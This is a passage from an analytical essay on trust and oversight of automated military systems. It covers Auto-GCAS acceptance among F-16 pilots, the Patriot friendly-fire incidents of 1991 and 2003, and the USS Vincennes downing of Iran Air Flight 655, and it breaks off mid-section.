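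A highly reliable system can make these errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Varying accuracy presumably gives people a reason to keep checking, but it also gives them more of the system's mistakes to catch, so the less accurate system is not necessarily safer. Engineers therefore cannot estimate the safety of a crew and its weapon together by assuming that the crew will stay as alert as it was when the weapon was less reliable.

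Loss of skill is a separate problem, because even an attentive operator can lack practice. When identification is automatic, operators spend their time confirming the computer's labels. They get little practice making identifications themselves, which is the skill they need most when the computer is wrong. Operators who notice that their skill has faded have more reason to rely on the machine, which further reduces their practice, while those who don't notice may overrule the machine when they shouldn't.

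Operators who are out of practice also learn less from experience. When the system applies a wrong label and nobody notices, the crew counts it as another success. Their estimate of the system's reliability can then rise partly because they have become worse at spotting errors. On a patrol when no missile is launched, the mistake may never be discovered. Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War are the usual military example of complacency, but the same conditions arise wherever a system works well and people mostly monitor it.

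Trainers can interrupt this process by having operators identify tracks by hand, or by inserting faults into exercises to show them what a failure looks like. Both take time, and operators learn less from a fault if they know it is coming.

### F-16 pilots and the collision-avoidance system

Researchers have seldom followed military users of an automated system after it entered service. The US Air Force did so with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. It is a safety system, not a weapon. Hickey reports in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* that ground collisions were the leading cause of F-16 and pilot losses, and that the Air Force formally fielded the system in 2014. Auto-GCAS can take over the flight controls without any action by the pilot. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe how it pulls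 the aircraft up at the last moment and then hands control back.

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system even though it could save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation*, a set of slides cleared for release in 2017 and hosted by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. Engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983. The slides attribute the later growth of trust to interviews and surveys of pilots, repeated redesign, transparency about what the system was doing, and visibility. By then the system had four confirmed saves. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* recounts the first save that the Air Force publicised, which took place over Syria.

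*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) examined what test pilots' trust depended on. The pilots wanted few nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot has the situation under control. They also wanted it to fly manoeuvres as a pilot would, and they wanted training with it. The first two preferences describe a system that acts predictably and only when needed, which supports including predictability in Montgomery's list.

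*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of a study of operational pilots that the Air Force planned to last four years. It uses semi-structured interviews with F-16 pilots. Hickey analysed a survey of 142 operational pilots from shortly after the system entered service. Both studies are more relevant to Aegis and Patriot than a study of a simulated dairy, because the pilots' lives depended on the system. But they describe early experience with Auto-GCAS, when many pilots had probably never felt it activate.

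Auto-GCAS waits until the last moment to act, so a competent pilot may fly for years without triggering it. He has to judge it largely by test results and by what happened to other pilots. A save is powerful evidence because the pilot survives to tell his squadron about it. If the system failed to act, the pilot would probably not survive to describe the failure, though investigators could reconstruct it from the wreckage and recorded data.

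Weapon crews have more difficulty telling whether their system was right. A pilot who finds himself climbing away from a mountain knows at once that the system was right. A crew that destroys a track sees it disappear from the screen, whether it was a missile or an allied aircraft. An unnecessary pull-up also mainly affects the pilot, who may be annoyed or endangered in combat, whereas an unnecessary launch can kill people outside the crew. Growing acceptance of Auto-GCAS therefore shows that military users can overcome strong distrust of a machine that takes control, but not that they would similarly come to accept automatic firing.

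### Familiarity with AI in general

Researchers can also study experience through surveys that compare people who know more about AI with people who know less. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. In the 2020 data, high familiarity with AI was associated with 9 per cent more support for vehicles, 10 per cent more for surgery and 6 per cent more for cyber defence than low familiarity, but with no significant increase for weapons. However, one part of the familiarity measure, using AI at home or at work, was associated with more support for weapons, so weapons are a less clear exception than the overall result suggests. Military service made no significant difference.

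The paper's subtitle says that familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". "Contempt" here means that people may resist the automation of tasks they are used to doing themselves. An officer who has spent years identifying tracks by hand could react this way, but the survey's evidence for such resistance is weak. The 123 respondents without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than those with one (2.52 against 2.37 on a four-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey found a stronger link between support and having let others drive. More than 60 per cent of those who had used ride-sharing apps supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42 per cent of those who never had.

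Average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03 in 2020, the lowest of the four uses, but rose to 2.31 when the question specified a mission highly important to national security. That fits Montgomery's view that people accept more automation when the stakes are higher. But the questions also differed in that one asked about supporting the technology and the other about using it.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested behaviour rather than opinion. The researchers showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent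 for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they understand.

The curve is suggestive, but a low rate of switching could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness, because half of the kinds of advice in the experiment were correct. The experiment also compared different people at one point in time rather than following anyone from novice to expert. Finally, knowing about AI in general is different from knowing how a particular weapon behaves.

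Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. They estimate with a statistical model that when the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

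The two groups appeared to reject correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds), but these figures are hard to interpret because the count of rejections seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted a cadet's first answer only about half the time. Yet the cadet analysis includes 516 rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

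Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also did better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but the groups also differed in nationality and were surveyed three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also had not spent years with an automated weapon, so their results are better evidence about the effects of preparation than of experience.

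### What quiet watches can teach

Even an operator who learns perfectly from experience can learn only about the conditions she has met. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The bound is therefore about 3 per cent after a hundred trials without a failure, and about 0.3 per cent after a thousand. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, its crew would need to see about 30,000 trials without a failure.

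If an Aegis crew has watched the system identify 3,000 airliners without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1 per cent, but only for airliners like those. Even for them, the bound is too low if most flew the same few routes and answered the same radio queries. Because Aegis follows fixed rules, the crew learns little from the hundredth nearly identical airliner that it didn't learn from the first.

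If the ship has never faced twenty missiles at once, *n* for that situation is zero, and the 3,000 airliners put no upper limit on the system's failure rate in such an attack. A mass attack would bring crowded screens, jamming, tracks that cross or disappear, and a frightened crew with little time. Simulations and live-fire tests can supply some of the missing trials, but only for the kinds of attack their planners thought to include.

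After years of quiet watches, a crew can therefore be justifiably confident in how the system handles routine traffic, yet have learned almost nothing about how it would perform in a large battle. Montgomery's interviewees expected a captain to allow automatic mode only in mortal danger, which is also when the captain's own experience with the system is least useful.

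## Too much trust: the Patriot missile batteries

US Army Patriot batteries fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army ended the war convinced that the system worked. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) argues that the Army's confidence after the Gulf War helped cause these deaths. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

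### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on Hawk, an earlier Army air defence missile. One of the main contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once someone approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computers did most of the rest. That was reasonable for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic to hit.

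Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace. Hawley and his colleagues found its automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks. Operators also had few ways to influence an automatic engagement. Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating, but when the first batteries entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use it.

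Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the engagement. In 1991, crews therefore switched to automatic mode to defend against Scuds.

The Army credited a battery near Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, with the first successful interception of a Scud on 18 January. But according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Iraq did not attack the area with ballistic missiles until 20 January. Patriot radars had picked up stray signals from American equipment, such as jamming pods and surveillance aircraft, and the computers had fired at targets that didn't exist. The department counted 20 false detections that January, and batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at them. Soldiers had no role in the decisions to fire. The false launches apparently stopped after 23 January, once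 technicians had changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars. Crews later switched to a mode in which they decided when to fire.

The Army did not learn from this to distrust automatic mode. Hawley writes that self-congratulation led to complacency, and complacency to unwarranted trust. Poor feedback contributed to that trust. Most reports did not identify the launches of 18 January as mistakes until after the war, so at first they counted as successes. The Army may also have overestimated Patriot's success against real missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, congressional and independent analysts later concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud it targeted.

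In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on what research had found about people supervising automation, and urged the Army, without success, to be cautious about automatic mode. The Army then shortened training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic mode the default. Patriot is therefore an odd example of trust after long experience, because the soldiers at the consoles had much less experience than the Army as a whole and learned from it to trust the system.

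### False tracks before the invasion

Some crews had reason to doubt Patriot before the invasion began. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait in early 2003. His *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes radar screens that showed missiles where there was nothing, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

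The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer could not reproduce the false tracks. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. When a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, one soldier at the controls wondered at first whether it was real.

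At least one battery then fired at a false target. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article about Riggs's reporting, quotes a log entry from about 12 hours before the first friendly fire incident. A battery had "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile launched before the crew could override the system. This is the clearest evidence that some batteries were in automatic mode. It also shows that the power to stop an engagement is of little use when the crew has no time to act.

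### The British Tornado

Patriot's assigned role in the war was to defend against ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). Batteries had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew launched, killing the pilot and navigator.

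The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found many contributing causes:

- The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
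- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircraft could not answer the battery's encrypted query.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
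- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The sources disagree about which mode Patriot was operating in. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic" but gives no mode for any single incident. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode either, but it describes a crew that decided to engage and could have delayed firing. This suggests semi-automatic mode, which Kahn and colleagues report for some of the incidents.

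The word "autonomous" has probably added to the confusion. The British inquiry found that the battery was operating autonomously, meaning without normal contact with its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which readers could easily take to mean that it fired by itself. The battery was more likely in semi-automatic mode, and if so, keeping a human in the loop did not prevent it from shooting down the Tornado.

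### The F-16 that fired on a battery

The next day, a Patriot radar south of Najaf, Iraq, locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a military spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board lists only two cases in which Patriot fired at allied aircraft, so the battery evidently did not fire at the F-16.

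The evidence about this battery's mode is weak. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an item on a military news site, reported without naming a source that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If the report is right, nobody was at the consoles to stop a launch.

The incident also shows that pilots had come to distrust Patriot. The Defense Science Board reports that the F-16 pilot fired on the battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. But Montgomery quotes another pilot, interviewed anonymously afterwards, who was glad that the battery was "now down one radar".

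### The Navy F/A-18

According to Montgomery, the Army kept using automatic mode after the Tornado incident because it thought a repeat was unlikely. Hawley writes that commanders did add a safeguard to give themselves a second look at each target. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. But if the computers had already selected a track to engage, returning a launcher to ready would fire a missile at it.

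Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, back to his aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre also classified the track as one. Seconds later, a second battery detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. According to a military summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

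The operators gave the reports more weight than they deserved. Agreement between two batteries is stronger evidence when their errors are independent, because two batteries that each made a particular error once in 1,000 cases would make it together only once in a million. But Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. When two radars help to create the same false track, their agreement is weak evidence that there is a missile.

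The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. There was no ballistic missile for the Patriot missiles to hit. Hawley thinks the seeker in the nose of one Patriot found White's aircraft instead, and that the crew may not have known for certain what they had hit.

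In the Post's account, by contrast, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs, whose sources were largely unnamed, agrees with Hawley that an order to bring up the launchers set off an automated launch. He adds that an operator could have pressed a key to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. The evidence that the system was in automatic mode is stronger here than in the other two incidents. Recordings might have settled the matter, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

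"Overtrust" describes only part of what went wrong. The battalion had seen false tracks for weeks, and its commanders had added a check. Operators trusted this track because it looked more convincing than earlier false ones, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The director misjudged what his own order would do.

### How many friendly targets to expect

Even a very reliable system will target some friendly aircraft when thousands of them are flying and there are few enemies. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by single aircraft) and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose each sortie had a 1 in 20,000 chance that Patriot would mistake it for an enemy and fire. Patriot would then be expected to fire on 41,000 ÷ 20,000, or about 2, friendly aircraft. If it also engaged all nine missiles, about 2 of its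 11 targets, or 19 per cent, would be friendly. This matches Hawley's count of two friendly fire incidents among 11 engagements.

In general, with *N* friendly sorties, *M* enemy missiles and a chance *p* of mistaking a sortie for an enemy, the friendly share of targets is

*Np* / (*Np* + *M*).

The first row below uses the figures from 2003, and the others are invented for comparison.

| Situation | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Chance of error per sortie | Expected friendly targets | Friendly share of targets |
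|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 19% |
| Ten times as many missiles | 41,000 | 90 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Many missiles, few friendly flights | 1,000 | 90 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | Under 0.1% |
| Iraq, 2003, with a tenth of the errors | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.2 | 2% |

An operator in the third situation should therefore trust a "hostile" label far more than one in Iraq, although the system is equally accurate in both. The third situation is closer to what Safeguard's designers had in mind. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. The friendly share is not the only thing that matters, because the additional enemy missiles in the second row make each label more believable but do not save either of the two friendly aircraft.

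The calculation is simplified in several ways. The rate of 1 in 20,000 was chosen to fit the outcome, so the match with Hawley's count is not evidence that the model is right. With only two events, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700.

The model also gives every sortie the same, independent chance of being shot at. But a Tornado with a broken IFF was in much more danger than an aircraft with a working one, and interference between radars could endanger several aircraft at once. Each sortie might also pass several batteries. The Defense Science Board points out that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the chance of error per observation was probably much lower than 1 in 20,000.

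Finally, the model treats labelling a track as hostile and firing at it as a single step. Patriot radars displayed false missile tracks hundreds of times before and during the invasion. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, only about one missile track in 23 was real. Operators rejected many of the false tracks, and others presumably disappeared or did not threaten anything the battery was defending. The count of 11 also leaves out the missile that a battery fired at a false track before the Tornado incident. Ding counts three friendly fire incidents among 12 engagements, but he includes the F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery.

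Crews could not have learned an error rate this low from experience. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming it would take about 60,000 sorties without a mistake, more than coalition aircraft flew in the campaign. A single battery saw only a fraction of those sorties, and most batteries never fired on a friendly aircraft during the war.

### Training or software?

Hawley blames the way the Army trusted the system and prepared its crews. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep operators alert during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, so the Army should not have relied on it. Crews also needed enough expertise to know when to doubt the system. But their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army treated success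 in them as proof that a crew was ready. The Army's own board of inquiry also criticised the drills.

According to Hawley, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. If so, the dispute over modes matters less than it seems.

Ding, a political scientist, looks for the cause earlier, in how the Department of Defense buys software. It has typically used a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Ding argues that this process leads to confusing controls, to hazards that nobody discovers because developers do not know how soldiers will use the system, and to known hazards that nobody fixes.

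One of his examples is a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in 1991. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had developed a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

Ding finds the same pattern in 2003. The Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in training exercises. Operational tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. He concludes that greater experience would probably not have reduced the risk much, because crews had so little time and information with which to overrule the system.

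Comparing different crews using the same software would be the best way to separate these explanations. Riggs gives two examples. On the night White died, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw their system reclassify the second F/A-18 in his flight from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw 15 apparent ballistic missiles at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

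These cases count against Ding's claim that the operators could have done little, but they do not prove that better training would have prevented the deaths. The first battery was further from the front and had more time, and the second had just learned of a fatal mistake. In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have been enough, but the crew had only a minute, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

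Other evidence weakens Ding's account of the Tornado. A fault in the British aircraft contributed to the identification failure, and changing how Raytheon developed Patriot's software would not have fixed it. The Defense Science Board also treated combat identification as a problem that went beyond Patriot. The quick repairs of January 1991 suggest that the Army could fix some faults in systems already in service when it considered them urgent. Ding's example of better development is a planning tool for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which programmers adapted using feedback from users. That tool had no role in identifying or firing at targets.

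Ding's argument is stronger on why the crews had so many errors to catch. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad before the crews ever operated the system, and testers had already found the danger. Hawley accepts much of this, since he also criticises the waterfall process and says it continued to harm Patriot. But Ding relies heavily on Hawley's research and interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hawley may also be inclined to find that events vindicated his 1992 warnings.

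The evidence best fits a combined explanation in which faults in software, equipment and communications produced false targets, and training made crews less likely to question them. A more direct test would give some crews longer training and comparable crews redesigned displays, then count how often each group fired on friendly aircraft in a simulator.

### What changed after 2003

Hawley reports that the Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 incident by barring Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of combat. No more ballistic missiles came after that. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

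Other changes dealt with the causes. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the Army added satellite radio links at battalion command centres and improved the software that identifies and classifies aircraft and matches tracks from different sources. The Defense Science Board called for operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions. Hawley writes that the Army added checks on engagement decisions, had trainees practise on situations like those of 2003, and taught them to query the system about its classifications. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system is not always right.

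In 2017, however, he found that many problems remained. The Army had not made training much longer, and had mostly added material to old courses instead of adopting the new methods specialists recommended. Operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. This suggests crews had learned to handle the known accidents better than unfamiliar ones.

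Hawley did not want the Army to give up automatic mode, because operators who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles. Little is public about which modes crews have used in Ukraine, where Patriot has been in combat since 2023, or in the 2026 war with Iran, so it is hard to tell how much their practice has changed. The two wars may call for different choices. A battery that faces repeated missile attacks with few friendly aircraft nearby has good reason to use automatic mode. A battery defending a base during a large allied air campaign may also face many missiles, but it has thousands of friendly flights to protect as well.

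## Too little trust: the Aegis warships

In the late 1960s, according to Montgomery, the Pentagon studied whether the Army and the Navy could combine the air defence systems they were planning, which became Patriot and Aegis. It concluded that a fully common system was not practical, and the services built separate systems that do much the same job. The Army made automatic mode the default on Patriot, while the Navy had a person authorise Aegis launches.

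### How the Navy keeps people in charge

On a warship, the authority to kill comes with command. In 1988, the standing orders of USS Vincennes gave it only to the captain and the tactical action officer, not to the officers who coordinated air defence for other ships, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

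The Navy also builds this principle into equipment such as the keyed Fire Inhibit Switch. On the day Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so even the ship's last line of defence could not fire until a person allowed it.

Kahn and colleagues see the same preference in the Navy's staffing and training. The sailors who identify tracks can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns crews that their IFF equipment may be faulty. If a contact does not reply, they should send as many aircraft as possible to it. But if time is short, they must assume that it is an enemy, which means relying on the equipment they were told to doubt. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot explain how that crew had learned to think.

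Montgomery's interviewees doubted Aegis in automatic mode partly because of radar clutter and partly because they were unsure how their doctrine statements interacted. Montgomery suspects that operators want a radar that detects every real object without any false detections. No radar can do that, because making it sensitive enough to catch a small, low missile also makes it pick up more waves and birds. The actual error rate is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators trust Aegis less than it deserves.

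Montgomery had seen the Navy's caution firsthand while standing watch on the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian speedboats often drove at American ships there, and the rules of engagement were called "disciplined restraint".

But keeping people in charge does not always produce restraint. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Navy commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes entered the Gulf a year later with full control of his weapons and a clear duty to use them in time.

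### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and another American ship were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10.17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Vincennes's radar detected the aircraft almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship.

An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", as orders required for every track that originated in Iran. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor supervising identification saw a reply in IFF Mode II, which military aircraft use. The Navy associated the reply's code, 1100, with Iranian F-14 fighters. The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another crew member added that label to the large screens.

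The crew of the Vincennes radioed repeated warnings, but the aircraft did not answer. Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 miles, but when the aircraft reached that distance he waited. One officer saw that it was climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

Rogers was also fighting the gunboats. A round had jammed in one of his two main guns, and the ship was turning at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, so hard that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. In the last 20 or 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away. Two missiles reached it 38 seconds later and killed all 290 people on board.

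The ship's data tapes contradict much of what the crew reported.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending; 7,800 feet in the report sent afterwards |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Flight path | Fairly steady course inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

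Fogarty estimated that Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft neared a range of ten miles.

Either period was long enough to check the altitude. Aegis recorded 7,000 feet when the airliner was 29 miles away, 8,400 feet at 25 miles, 11,230 feet at 16 miles and 12,370 feet at 12 miles. Anyone who read the figure twice, half a minute apart, could have seen that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers and his advisers had very little time to work out who was flying it, but whether it was diving was a simpler question, and a lack of attention hindered them more there than a lack of time.

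### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude correctly and received the right IFF code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner from these data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, a claim often made in popular retellings, but the investigation does not support it.

The data did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, and Iranian military aircraft had done so, sometimes while flying along commercial routes. People had to identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to do this.

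People had given the track the wrong identities, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then F-14. An officer who trusted the large screens completely would have believed that a fighter was approaching.

Some of the best evidence that the aircraft was an airliner came from outside Aegis. The Navy had recently sent its ships in the Gulf a timetable that listed Flight 655 at 9.50 on Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The identification supervisor looked at the commercial schedule when the track appeared, but the flight was late.

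### Would trusting the machine have saved it?

Trusting Aegis could mean believing its data or letting it fire. Fogarty considered only trust in its data. He concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used the system as his only source of tactical information.

The correct data would have shown neither a Mode II reply nor a descent, the two signs that made the track look like a fighter beginning an attack. Rogers would still have faced an aircraft from a partly military airfield that was flying toward his ship and not answering his warnings. But its silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. A briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. Vincennes also used the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor it.

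The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted much the same without the F-14 label, and that the report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe had some reason to play down the errors, because he had repeated them in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor.

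The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, did not have Aegis, but its crew saw the same aircraft climbing and received a Mode III reply. Two of them recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because it was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle, but it shows that an experienced officer could look at correct data and decide not to worry.

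On balance, believing the data would have improved the airliner's chances, though by how much is impossible to say.

If Aegis had been left to fire by itself, the outcome would have depended on the doctrine statements in force. The published investigation describes an identification rule for aircraft flying at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's speed. That rule would not have labelled Flight 655 an enemy. But the crew might have entered the standing order as a doctrine statement, so that Aegis labelled every track from Iran "assumed enemy", and added a rule to fire on any such track within ten miles. Automatic mode would then have eliminated the crew's misreading of the airliner as descending, but Aegis would still have shot it down because it would have been carrying out a bad order.

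The case also doesn't fit neatly under "too little trust". The identification supervisor believed a reading on his own equipment. Rogers's superior, who approved the engagement from a command ship in Bahrain, had no usable live data link to check the Aegis ship's report. Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among the superior's reasons for approving, but the report's most important claim, that the aircraft was an F-14, came from a sailor's mistake.

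Rogers relied on his main air warfare adviser, who relied on the people calling out reports. The adviser later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. He didn't look at the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him, though there is no sign that he distrusted it.

### Was the display to blame?

The large screens could show a track's identity, course and speed, but not its current altitude, which appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to remember the previous number or wait for the next.

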